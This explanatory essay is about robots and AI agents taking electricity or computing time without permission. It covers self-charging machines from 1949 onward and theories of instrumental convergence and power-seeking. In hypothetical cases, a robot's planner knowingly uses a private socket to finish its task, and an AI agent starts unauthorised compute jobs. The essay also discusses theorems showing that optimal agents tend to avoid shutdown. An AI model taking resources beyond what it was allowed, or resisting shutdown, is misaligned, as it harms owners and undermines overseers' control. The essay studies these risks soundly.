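# Autonomous machines that take energy and physical resources without permission

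## What counts as a machine taking power it is not entitled to?

Delivery robots are small electric vehicles that carry meals and parcels along pavements without a driver. One widely used model, from Starship Technologies, weighs 35 kg, carries up to 10 kg and travels at up to 6 km/h, according to Wevolver's product listing *Starship Technologies*. The company's robots had made more than 9 million deliveries in seven countries by December 2025, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). Suppose one of these robots runs low on charge halfway through a round, next to a shop with an outdoor socket. It plugs itself in, draws enough energy to finish the round and leaves. Nobody at the shop agreed to this, and the shop pays for the energy in its next bill.

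A machine makes an unauthorised draw when it takes energy from a socket, line, charger or battery without the consent of whoever controls it. The definition does not depend on damage, motive or the amount taken. For example, a robot that plugs itself into a shop's socket without the shopkeeper's consent has made an unauthorised draw. If the shopkeeper had agreed beforehand, there would be no objection. This example is invented, but robots that connect themselves to chargers do exist.

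The robot is also an embodied agent, meaning an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) is among the sources with a stricter definition, which includes learning through perception and action, and it concedes that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from older robotics. The looser definition suits this subject better because a machine that doesn't learn can still take power without permission. An electric car that its driver plugs in falls outside the looser definition because the driver performs the act. The robot's deploying party is the business that put it on the street, which may not be the company that made it.

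### Who can give permission

A user of electricity gets permission through a tariff, a contract or consent. A tariff is a utility's schedule of prices and conditions, and a customer who accepts it may draw power through the meter. In the United States, state regulators approve most of these rates, though some states also let competing retailers sell at market prices, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). A robot company might have a contract to rent a parking bay with a charger. Consent can be informal, such as a nod from a shopkeeper.

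Permission to take power must come from whoever controls the supply. The utility controls its lines up to the meter, so only it can let a robot connect to the cable in the street. Beyond the meter, the shop that pays for the power, rather than the utility, normally decides whether a robot may use its sockets, although a landlord may control the outdoor sockets of a shared building and a lease may limit what a tenant can allow. Whoever deploys the robot can order it to charge, but that order does not replace permission from the utility or the shop.

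A well-known human case depended on whether the owner had given permission. In November 2013 Kaveh Kamooneh plugged his Nissan Leaf, an electric car, into an outside socket at a middle school near Atlanta while his son was at tennis. Fox News' *Nissan Leaf driver charged with stealing five cents worth of electricity* reports that he put the amount at about five cents' worth and that police arrested him eleven days later for "theft by taking without consent". The officer sought a warrant only after checking that the school had not given permission, according to The Truth About Cars' *Cops Nab Electric Leaf Owner Before He Can Ride Free* (2013). The amount made no difference to the police. FindLaw's *Electric Car Owner Charged With Stealing 5 Cents' Worth of Power* (2013) quotes a sergeant as saying, "A theft is a theft."

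Kamooneh told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that plugging in around town had never been a problem before. At a doctor's office he had once asked the security guard, who found it strange that he asked. Much everyday charging depends on this kind of unwritten tolerance, which can be withdrawn without notice. It is also unclear whether a guard has any authority to give away a doctor's electricity, but few people would raise the question when the electricity is worth a nickel.

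Permission can also depend on who takes the power and what for. In July 2015 British police arrested a man named Lee who had charged his iPhone from a socket on a London Overground train. A spokeswoman for the transport authority told The Independent that stickers near the sockets reserve them for cleaners. The police first held Lee on suspicion of abstracting electricity, the offence in English law of dishonestly using, wasting or diverting electricity without due authority. They soon dropped that allegation and reported him for unacceptable behaviour instead, according to the police statement in IBTimes UK's *Man arrested for 'abstracting electricity' after charging iPhone*. Lee said there was no clear sign next to the socket, according to AllAboutLaw's *Artist arrested for abstracting electricity*.

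Under the terms of that sticker, a cleaning robot could presumably have taken power, but a delivery robot on the same train could not. To respect the limit, a machine would have to see the sticker, read it and work out whether the limit excluded it. Two parties to the London case disagreed about whether the words were there.

### The meter, and who bears the loss

Utilities sell electricity by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the amount of energy that flows in one hour at a rate of one kilowatt (kW). A 2 kW charger running for three hours delivers 6 kWh. The meter counts kilowatt-hours where the utility's network connects to the customer's wiring.

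Some of the energy that enters a network never appears on a bill. Technical loss is energy that wires and transformers turn into heat on the way to customers. Non-technical loss is energy that the utility delivers but does not bill because of theft, faulty meters, accounting errors or meter tampering, which makes a meter record less than the customer used. Not all non-technical loss is dishonest, and *Non-technical losses*, by the British network operator UK Power Networks, gives as its first example an unmetered connection that uses more electricity than expected. According to *Advancing Power Sectors' Self-Reliance Through Electricity System Loss Reduction*, a note from the American development agency USAID, total losses in the United States average about 5% and are mostly technical, while in developing countries with high losses most of the loss is non-technical.

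The delivery robot at the shop's wall adds nothing to non-technical loss, because the shop's meter correctly records the energy it takes and the shop pays the utility for it. The extra charge is too small to stand out on the shop's monthly bill. If the robot had connected to the street cable, ahead of any meter, the utility would have borne the loss, which could have shown up as a gap between energy supplied and energy billed. Methods that look for such a gap are therefore of little help to the shopkeeper.

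### Four causes of the same act

The meter reading also doesn't show why the robot plugged in. At least four sequences of events could have led it to use the same socket, and they require different remedies.

A delivery robot that plugs into a socket without permission may be following a person's instructions. Human staff monitor delivery robots and can step in when complications arise, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, and one of them might notice the low battery, see the socket and send the command. An intruder who had got into the control system could do the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word "misuse" for cases in which a user intentionally instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum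 and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Taking a few cents of electricity is not catastrophic, but a robot that reliably follows instructions will also follow them for someone who wants free power.

The software may contain no notion of permission. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates fleets of two, four and six robots that share one or two charging stations. Each robot starts to charge when its energy falls to 25% of capacity and goes back to work when the battery is full. In a hospital that owns all its chargers, this rule can work without any record of who owns them. If the robot were moved to a street and its list of stations replaced with a map of every socket in reach, it would drive to the shop's wall while every component worked as its engineers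 intended.

The software may also represent permission but get the facts wrong. Its map may still list a socket that the shop stopped sharing last month, or a faulty position reading may wrongly place the robot at the neighbour's wall, where its deploying party has a contract. Perlo and colleagues note that vision-language models can misidentify an object and then build a plausible but unsafe plan around it. Misreading a sticker would be a minor example of this error.

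In the last case, nobody ordered the robot to use the socket, and its data correctly mark the socket as private. Its planning software calculates that it cannot complete its deliveries without more energy, identifies the socket as the nearest source, and plans to draw from it anyway. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes instrumental goals like this one, which a system adopts in pursuit of its main task without anyone having trained them into it. The paper gives the example of a robot with hard assignments that seeks to upgrade its computing resources, and adds that even an agent with benign goals has an incentive to stay in operation.

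### Which of them is misalignment

Researchers define this differently. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A machine that plans to use a socket it knows is marked private fits that definition. A machine that has no notion of permission or misreads the sticker does not, because it doesn't know it is causing harm. If an operator orders the machine to use the socket, that is misuse. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they define knowing very broadly, to include "instinctive" biases a model has learned and cases in which training has taught it that a harmful action is good. A neural network that learned to use private sockets because its training rewarded finished deliveries could therefore count as misaligned, while a machine following a hand-written charging rule would not.

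Sinha and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as any robot behaviour that violates the values of stakeholders or society, even when the user means well. One of their examples is a robot that crushes a bag of chips by gripping it too hard. By that definition, the rule that doesn't account for permission is also misaligned, and misreading the sticker probably is too. The test in the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, is whether the system's goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly".

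The last three words of that quotation matter if the developer also deploys the robots and is willing to let them take electricity from other people's sockets. A robot that plans its own thefts would then be doing what its developer wants, so it would not be misaligned under Shah and colleagues' definition, though it could be under the report's.

The narrower test is more useful for tracing the cause of a particular power draw. Under this test, the draw is misalignment if the system had the information that it was not allowed, no person told it to go ahead, and it drew the power because doing so served its task. Separating out the other causes shows what needs fixing. A missing notion of permission is fixed in the specification, a misread sticker through testing, and an operator's bad command through access controls and discipline.

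Real incidents will often mix these categories, as Shah and colleagues say of their own. A dispatcher who types "finish the round whatever happens" makes it more likely that the robot will plan to use the socket, even though the command doesn't mention it. To classify such a case, investigators need the command log, the map data, the camera images and any record the planner left. The planner's record can still be misleading. Sinha and colleagues describe robots that produce a plan that looks sound and then act against it.

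A robot can also be misaligned while it is authorised to take power. If the shopkeeper lets the robot use the socket but its operator has forbidden charging away from the depot, a robot that plugs in disobeys its operator without taking anything it lacks permission to take.

### What the energy is worth

The electricity a single robot takes costs little. American commercial customers, such as the shop, paid an average of 14.47 cents per kWh in August 2026, according to the EIA, while households paid 18.16 cents and industry 9.64. iFixit's *Roborock Q5* lists a 14.4-volt, 5,200 mAh battery for that robot vacuum, or about 75 watt-hours (0.075 kWh). The Roomba i7's battery holds about half as much, according to iFixit's *iRobot Roomba i Series Parts*. Wevolver lists 1,260 watt-hours for the Starship robot. *F.03 Battery Development*, by the maker of the humanoid robot Figure 03, lists 2.3 kWh,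 enough for five hours at peak performance. Electric car batteries vary widely, so the 60 kWh in the table is a round, assumed figure. For comparison, NVIDIA rates its DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips, at 14.5 kW, or 348 kWh over a day at full load.

| Machine | Energy | Cost at 14.47 cents per kWh | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum (Roborock Q5), full charge | 0.075 kWh | 1 cent | iFixit |
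| Delivery robot (Starship), full charge | 1.26 kWh | 18 cents | Wevolver |
| Humanoid (Figure 03), full charge | 2.3 kWh | 33 cents | Figure |
| Electric car, full charge | 60 kWh | $8.68 | Assumed round figure |
| Server with eight AI chips, one day | 348 kWh | $50.36 | NVIDIA |

Chargers waste some energy. At the 90% efficiency assumed in the hospital simulation, the socket supplies about a ninth more than the battery stores. The robot beside the shop may need much less than a full charge. *Analytical model for large-scale design of sidewalk delivery robot systems* (2023) puts consumption at 28.7 watt-hours per mile, so the electricity to travel a mile back to the depot costs less than half a cent. Starship's *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* compares the energy for one delivery to that for boiling a cup of tea, which is roughly what the robot would use over that mile. A robot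 that stole a full charge every day for a year would cost its victims about $67. The server, running all year at full load, would use about $18,400 worth of electricity.

When a robot uses a busy charger without permission, the owner loses charging time, which matters more than the price of the electricity. A robot that fills a 4 kWh battery from 25% at 1 kW takes about 50 cents' worth of electricity but occupies the station for at least three hours. In the hospital simulation, the mean wait for a charger ranged from about 20 minutes for two robots with small batteries to 487 minutes for six robots with large ones. The number and power of the stations mattered more than battery capacity.

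Unauthorized use of computing time also counts, for much the same reason. A program that runs on a server without the owner's agreement takes both metered electricity and the use of the hardware. Running a DGX B300 server at full load for an hour uses about $2.10 of electricity at the commercial rate. The chips account for most of the consumption. Supermicro (2026) rates the eight B300 chips in its own version of the server at 1,100 watts each, or 8.8 kW in all. The owner also loses an hour of expensive equipment that could have been doing paid work.

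Taking computing time requires only access to an account. The data centre's meter records the energy correctly and the owner pays for it, just as the shop did. The same four causes apply. An employee can order the job, a scheduling program may have no record of whose budget it is spending, somebody may have set up the account wrongly, or an AI agent may start extra jobs because more computing helps with its task. A delivery robot can be involved in both kinds of taking. Many of the AI models that control robots are too large to run on the robot, as Sinha and colleagues note, and run in remote data centres instead. A robot plugged into the shop's wall may therefore also be drawing power through a second meter many miles away.

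## Can machines already find and draw their own power?

Since the late 1940s, engineers have been building machines that look for their own power. To do this without help, a machine must detect that its battery is low, find a source, connect to it and leave once it has enough energy. Several well-known machines did only some of these steps, and people did the rest.

### The tortoises and the Beast

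In December 1949 W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots named Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had a photocell that turned with its steering, and two vacuum tubes that amplified the photocell's signal. The tortoises drove towards a moderate light and veered away from a very bright one.

*The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) explains how Walter used this behaviour to get the tortoises to recharge. He built a hutch with a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger inside. A tortoise with a fresh battery turned away from the lamp. It needed no battery gauge, because its amplifiers weakened as the battery ran down, until the same lamp had only the effect of a moderate light and the tortoise drove in. The charger then held it in place until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again.

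Holland found no record that the tortoises' full recharging cycle ever ran with complete success, though popular accounts such as Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describe them as dancing near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then going in. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, left alone, would run out of energy along the way. Time-exposure photographs do show Elsie finding her way into the hutch, so the doubt is about the recharging. A BBC newsreel also shows her heading directly for it, but Holland thinks somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering to make her go straight. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but never got a new charger.

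In the early 1960s, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland went further with a machine that charged itself from ordinary wall outlets. Its engineers called it the Beast, or Mod II, and it had no computer. According to *A Visit With Mod II* (1964), a report in the magazine Mechanix Illustrated, it worked at that stage entirely by touch. A head on a boom rolled along the corridor wall. When the head met a rectangle the size of an outlet's cover plate while the charge was low, the machine switched from patrol to what its engineers called feeding, and groped about until its prongs went in.

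Other touch sensors kept the Beast moving between charges. Small "shoes" under the chassis dropped when they passed over the edge of a stair, which made the Beast back up, and a metal bumper detected collisions. When one pattern of movement failed or went on too long, the circuits switched to another, such as making the Beast shake itself free from a dead end. The engineers later added sonar, which let it keep to the middle of a hallway. They also added a photocell circuit to spot outlets from a distance, according to Moravec's *Hopkins Beast* (1998). This worked because the outlets were black and the hallways white, as Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hopkins Beast* describes them.

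The Beast has a better record than the tortoises. Hall (1964) reported in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself* that it operated for more than 400 hours in almost a year. It spent over three quarters of that time at the outlets and less than 100 hours roaming. The Mechanix Illustrated reporter watched it tour a corridor, return to the outlet where it had started and plug itself in. It was supposed to charge for about 40 minutes but left early and blundered around, apparently because its circuits tended to overheat while charging. The engineers also interrupted their "survival tests" for weekends, when they carted the machine to the workshop. Even so, it carried out every step of finding and drawing its own power in a building full of people at work.

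### Plugging into ordinary sockets

Decades later, researchers returned to the problem with robots that had arms. Hizook's *Self Feeding Robots* (2010) describes a robot from a 2002 MIT master's thesis that recognised outlets with a camera. In June 2009 the PR2, a research robot from the company Willow Garage, also used vision to plug itself into nine different office outlets. Early versions of the method relied on a checkerboard pattern on the plug and worked only with orange outlets, but the team soon extended it to many others.

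Intel's laboratory in Seattle built a robot called Marvin that found the socket without a camera. Sensors in its plug detected the weak electric field around a live outlet, which alternates 60 times a second in the United States. *Robot, feed thyself* (Mayton, LeGrand and Smith, 2010) emphasises that the building needed no modification and describes the technique as faster and more accurate than earlier vision-based systems. According to Xconomy's *Intel Labs Seattle Shows Off New Sensing Interfaces, Self-Charging Robot, Wireless Power*, Marvin started with a map of the lab that included the outlets, so it did not have to search the building. It drove to one of them and plugged itself in after about a minute of slow adjustments.

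It is hard to tell how reliable either robot was. Hizook does not report how many attempts the nine successful outlets took, and the abstract of the Marvin paper gives no success rate. The demonstrations prove that a robot can use a standard socket, but they give little indication of how often one would fail in a building its engineers had never seen.

A 2010 Hizook article argued that home and office robots should, at a minimum, be able to use unmodified outlets, and called docking stations like the Roomba's a quick fix. Much of the industry has settled for docks. Robot vacuums return to one, and the simulated hospital robots described earlier share charging stations. With a dock in a known place, a robot avoids most of the work of finding an outlet and lining up a plug.

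### Charging from a power line

Drones have a stronger reason to use other sources, since they can carry only small batteries and often work far from any dock. In 2024 a team at the University of Southern Denmark demonstrated a drone that recharges from overhead power lines. It weighs 4.3 kg and can fly for only 7.5 minutes (Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations*).

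The drone uses a camera to see which way the power line's cables run and a radar to detect where they are. Software combines the two to estimate each cable's position and updates the estimate as the drone moves. The drone then approaches from below and closes a gripper around one cable.

It charges by induction. The alternating current in a power line creates a constantly changing magnetic field around the cable. When a magnetic core closes around the cable, the field drives a current in a coil wound on the core, which charges the battery. In the Danish drone, the core also holds the machine on the line.

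The longest test lasted more than two hours and included five cycles of flying, landing, charging and taking off. The drone broke off one landing because it had strayed outside its safety margins, then tried again by itself. The paper concludes that the system can operate "indefinitely", but two hours of operation is limited evidence for that. Between charges, the drone only hovered under the cable and did no inspection work.

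A person started and stopped every charge by clicking a button on a laptop, but everything else in the test was automatic. The software can start and stop charging based on battery voltage, but the team used only about 20% of the battery each time to fit in as many cycles as possible. The test therefore showed that the drone could find a line and draw power from it, but not that a low battery would trigger it to do so.

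The drone charges slowly unless the line carries a large current. It struggles to take off below 45% charge, so the team calculated how long it would take to restore the other 55%. On a line carrying 100 amperes, the drone gets 15 watts and needs 5.8 hours. The test line carried about 300 amperes and supplied 50 watts, so the same charge would take roughly an hour and three quarters. At 1,000 amperes the drone would get 181 watts and need 28 minutes, but the team extrapolated this from measurements up to 300 amperes. The 55% charge gives at most 7.5 minutes of flight, and the energy would cost a little over a cent at the American commercial rate.

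A fixed-wing drone can run on less power, but it also collects less. The harvester in *A Lightweight Device for Energy Harvesting from Power Lines*, built for this type of drone, weighs 420 grams and supplies at most 3.3 watts.

Hoang and colleagues used a low-voltage test line and left bad weather to future work. A Munich company, Nomadic Drones, has since taken the idea to working grids. Its 4 kg drones land on live lines of up to 420,000 volts, charge by induction and measure the cable's temperature and sag, which helps the operator judge how much current the cable can safely carry. Nexithon Technologies' *The drone that lives on the power line it monitors* (2026), an investment firm's article based largely on company figures, reports about 30 drones working with roughly six grid operators in Germany, Norway and the United States. The drones have operated in temperatures down to −25°C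 and spent more than 20,000 hours on live lines, an average of about four weeks each.

These drones have permission. *Self-Charging Drones Offer Utilities Continuous Line Maintenance* (Futrell, 2025) reports that Nomadic works with utilities such as Westnetz, one of Germany's largest distribution operators. An onlooker could not know this. When a picture of one on a cable reached the front page of Reddit, commenters guessed that it was a spy drone or a tired pigeon.

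### Robots that change their own batteries

Full-size humanoid robots typically run for two to four hours on a charge, according to the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours*, 2026). A factory that runs all day would need spare robots to work while others charge. Several manufacturers instead have the robot swap its empty battery for a full one.

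UBTECH advertises its Walker S2 as the first humanoid robot that can change its own battery, which it does in under three minutes. *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* reports that the robot walks to a charging station, where it can either plug in or swap its battery for one on the charger. It chooses based on the priority of its tasks, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping*. Boston Dynamics says that its Atlas also walks to a charging station, changes its own batteries and goes back to work. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that Atlas runs for about four hours per charge and swaps batteries in under three minutes. Atlas would therefore spend about 1% of its time refuelling, not counting the walk to the station, compared with more than 75% for the Beast.

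The Walker S2 is already a commercial product. According to Shenzhen Government Online, UBTECH began mass production in November 2025, took 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million) in orders for humanoid robots that year, and expected to be able to make more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026. Airbus and Texas Instruments have bought the robot, but MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes UBTECH's partnerships with such companies as pilots and concept tests so far.

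Battery self-swapping may be spreading to newer humanoids. UBTECH's Walker S3, unveiled in late November 2026, runs for up to eight hours and allows a battery to be replaced without a shutdown, but TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) does not specify whether the robot can do this itself. According to Shaik's *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (2026), Samsung may show a humanoid in January 2027 that swaps its own two batteries in ten minutes.

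The victim would lose more from a battery swap without permission than from a stolen charge, because the robot would leave an empty pack and take a full one that might also be newer and in better condition. But a humanoid's battery pack probably fits only its own manufacturer's robots, so there are few places where a robot could make such a swap.

### Who decided where each machine may charge

In every case people settled the question before the machine started looking for power.

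| Machine | Where it could draw power | Who decided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoises | A hutch with a charger | Walter, who built the hutch | Holland |
| Hopkins Beast | Wall outlets it could reach in the laboratory | The engineers who let it loose there | Hall |
| PR2 | Office outlets | The engineers who set up the test | Hizook |
| Marvin | Outlets on its map of the lab | The engineers who gave it the map | Xconomy |
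| Danish drone | A line at an airport in Odense | The researchers, who had the line at their disposal | Hoang and colleagues |
| Nomadic's drones | Lines of about six grid operators | The operators, by agreement with the company | Nexithon Technologies |
| Atlas | A designated battery station | Whoever sets up the station in the factory | Electronics For You |
| Walker S2 | A charging station | Whoever sets up the station in the factory | *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* |

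None of the published descriptions mentions a machine checking whether it has permission. The Danish paper describes the drone's decisions in the most detail. The drone uses battery voltage to decide when to charge and safety margins to decide when to abandon a landing, and nothing in its software refers to who controls the line. The only legal restriction the paper mentions is that the drone could not fly while crewed aircraft were in the area. The Walker S2 chooses how to refuel, but the factory has already decided where.

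Marvin's map and Atlas's designated station come closest to representing permission. A robot that charges only at listed places will stay within its permissions, without having any concept of them, if somebody lists only places where it is allowed to charge. Marvin's map, however, recorded only where the outlets were. That was enough in Intel's own lab, where Marvin was allowed to use all of them, but a similar map of the delivery robot's street would include outlets it was not allowed to use.

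The machines also differ in what would happen if they ended up in the wrong place. An Atlas in a building without a compatible station would probably run out of power, as would a tortoise without its hutch. The Beast could have plugged into any outlet of the right size and shape, including one in the building next door. Marvin's sensor could detect whether an outlet was live, but not whose it was, because a neighbour's outlet gives off the same field. An ordinary socket supplies whatever connects to it, unlike a charger that requires identification before it switches on.

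Power lines also supply any drone that can draw power from them, whoever owns it. Nomadic plans to let customers move their drones along the grid remotely from 2027. Lines belonging to different companies can run close together, and a perception system like the Danish one detects only where each cable is and which way it runs. The boundaries between operators' lines would have to come from a map, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

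## Why would a machine take resources nobody told it to take?

Nomadic's drones and the humanoids at their battery stations draw power in places that people chose. A delivery robot might instead plan to use a socket it has identified as private, because the power would help it finish its round. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a capable machine with almost any goal would tend to behave this way. Their thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as energy and other resources.

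### The argument from usefulness

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro published a list of what he called basic AI drives, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes these drives as tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains the drive for resources: an agent with more of them will be better at achieving its end goals. This applies even to a machine that doesn't value resources for their own sake. A machine that only calculates digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more resources, because it could then calculate more digits.

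*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have sensible goals. Instrumental convergence then offers a way to predict what a machine will do when nobody knows its goals. Resources, among other things, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about that inference.

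Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks of power as the number of options an agent has, and lists energy among the resources useful for a very wide variety of objectives. In one of his examples, an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This may do a lot of harm, but it is not power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted people who tried to take the grid away from it.

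Carlsmith applies the thesis to systems that outperform the best humans at work such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Pavement robots are not that capable, but a robot needs only a planner and a map of sockets where it can charge its battery to take electricity.

### What the mathematics proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of the argument into a theorem. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the world is a finite list of states. In each state the agent can take certain actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, meaning no other way of acting would earn more reward.

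The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so only the states they settle into matter. If an agent could settle in either of two separate groups of states, and relabelling the states would turn the smaller group into part of the larger one, then settling in the larger group is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible order, at least as many of those assignments will favour the larger group as the smaller.

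For example, imagine a robot with an almost flat battery next to a socket. If it charges, it can reach any of three end states: parked at the depot, at a customer's door or at a repair shop. If it doesn't charge, it can reach only a fourth, stranded on the pavement. Nobody knows which state its reward function favours, so we can treat the four rewards as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so charging is the best choice in three cases out of four.

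The paper also measures an agent's power, which is roughly the average reward it could earn across many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the charged robot has a power of 3/4 and the stranded one has a power of 1/2.

This calculation doesn't depend on who owns the socket, so it would come out the same at the robot's own depot. The theorem also adds little when people already know a machine's goal, and is more informative when they don't. A delivery robot's engineers reward it for deliveries, so if it needs power to deliver, it has a use for the socket regardless of what other reward functions would favour.

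Gaining more power is not always optimal for an agent. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3 on their scale) is optimal with a probability of only one third. A delivery robot could face a similar choice. Suppose it has enough charge to reach two of three addresses, and a full battery would let it reach all three. Stopping to charge is worthwhile only if the third address has the highest reward; otherwise it just delays the robot.

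The paper's best-known conclusion is that optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off, because a machine that has been switched off for good stays in one state forever, while a running machine can usually reach many. Optimal agents also tend to avoid dying in the video game Pac-Man, under most reward functions and not just the game's own score. A flat battery has much the same effect as shutdown if nobody recharges it. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

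### Energy as an all-purpose resource

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and tries to get the best final outcome on average. It can rank the outcomes in any way, as long as it prefers some to others. Tarsney compares positions in the tree by what the agent could bring about from each.

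In one of Tarsney's definitions, an agent gains power when the range of results it can bring about expands in every direction. More money, energy or computing power might have this effect, because these resources help with any goal the agent might have. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals will almost certainly choose such a gain if it gives up nothing in return. It will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get the gain, if the risk is small enough. Tarsney concedes that treating real resources this way involves "quite a bit of idealization". A robot that spends half an hour charging, for example, can then travel farther but may arrive late.

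Most real choices involve such trade-offs, and Tarsney also proves that no general ranking of positions by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the rest at a sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally will choose the first option, to rule out the bad one. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, because it prefers a half chance of getting that outcome to a third. So nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

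Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. It may be of little use for understanding agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and seeking power is risky. Even with a full battery, a delivery robot is far from having absolute power, so the specific drawbacks and benefits of taking a charge matter more than the general theorem.

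### Useful does not mean taken

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom combined: that resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that agents are likely to pursue those resources. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

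The same distinction applies to the robot at the shop's wall. Suppose its planner assigns a value of 10 to finishing the round. The robot has a 0.4 chance of finishing without a charge and is certain to finish with one. If it uses the socket, somebody has a 0.05 chance of noticing, which brings a penalty of 20 but does not stop the round.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on without charging | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
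| Take the power, if permission counts for nothing | 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 |
| Take the power, if unauthorised use itself counts as −8 | 10 − 1 − 8 = 1 |

Taking the power gains the robot 6, because it raises the chance of finishing from 0.4 to 1, and the expected penalty is 1. A robot that ignores permission therefore takes the power. The power is just as useful to a robot that also counts unauthorised use as minus 8, but that robot carries on without charging.

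Penalties alone would have to be much larger to have the same effect. At a 5% chance of being noticed, the penalty would have to exceed 120 to outweigh the gain. With the penalty at 20, the chance of being noticed would have to exceed 30%. The same arithmetic applies to deterring human thieves, but a penalty deters a machine only if its planner counts it. A fine on whoever deployed the robot won't affect the robot's decision unless someone includes the fine in the planner's calculation.

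A fixed penalty for unauthorised use also fails if the task is valuable enough. If finishing the round were worth 20 instead of 10, the robot would gain 12 and lose 9 by taking the power, so it would plug in. The penalty of 8 is enough only while finishing is worth less than 15. A dispatcher might push the value past that point by marking a parcel as extremely urgent. Thorstad uses the phrase "rapid swamping" for a much more dangerous version, in which an agent values its goals so highly that they outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

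A legitimate source of power can also change the planner's choice. Suppose the robot has a 0.95 chance of finishing if it tries to reach a charger it is allowed to use. That option is worth 9.5, compared with 9 for the shop's socket, so even the planner that ignores permission would choose it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that an agent might have reason to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts. For example, more shopkeepers might be willing to share their sockets with a robot that has a record of paying for its power.

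Carlsmith accepts that objectives can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. He also discusses the objection that most people don't seem very power-hungry, and replies that this depends on how easily they could get power. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A robot would gain only a little from an unlocked socket a metre away, but it could take the electricity with almost no effort.

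How far ahead a machine plans also matters. Carlsmith notes that systems with short-term objectives have weaker reasons to gather resources that are useful only later. A robot that plans only to the end of its round has no use for a store of spare batteries, which would limit how much it takes from the shop, but it would still have a reason to plug in for one charge.

### Where the goals come from

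Both the theorem and Tarsney's results concern agents whose goals could be almost anything. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even for such agents, the case for convergence is weaker than Bostrom suggested. Agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their present desires, and that give them more choices later. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explained that "bias" means only that a choice has a higher probability than it would if all the options were equally likely. With ten options, a bias towards one could mean a probability of 11% rather than 10%.

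Charging in the first example would count as a bias because its probability is 75%, when an even split would be 50%. But a bias towards having more choices is not necessarily a bias towards taking things from people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. On a much smaller scale, a robot that takes power from a shop may lose the chance to charge there with permission next week.

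Tarsney replies, in effect, that weak predictions can still be alarming, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That reply depends on how much is at stake, and the shopkeeper stands to lose only a few cents.

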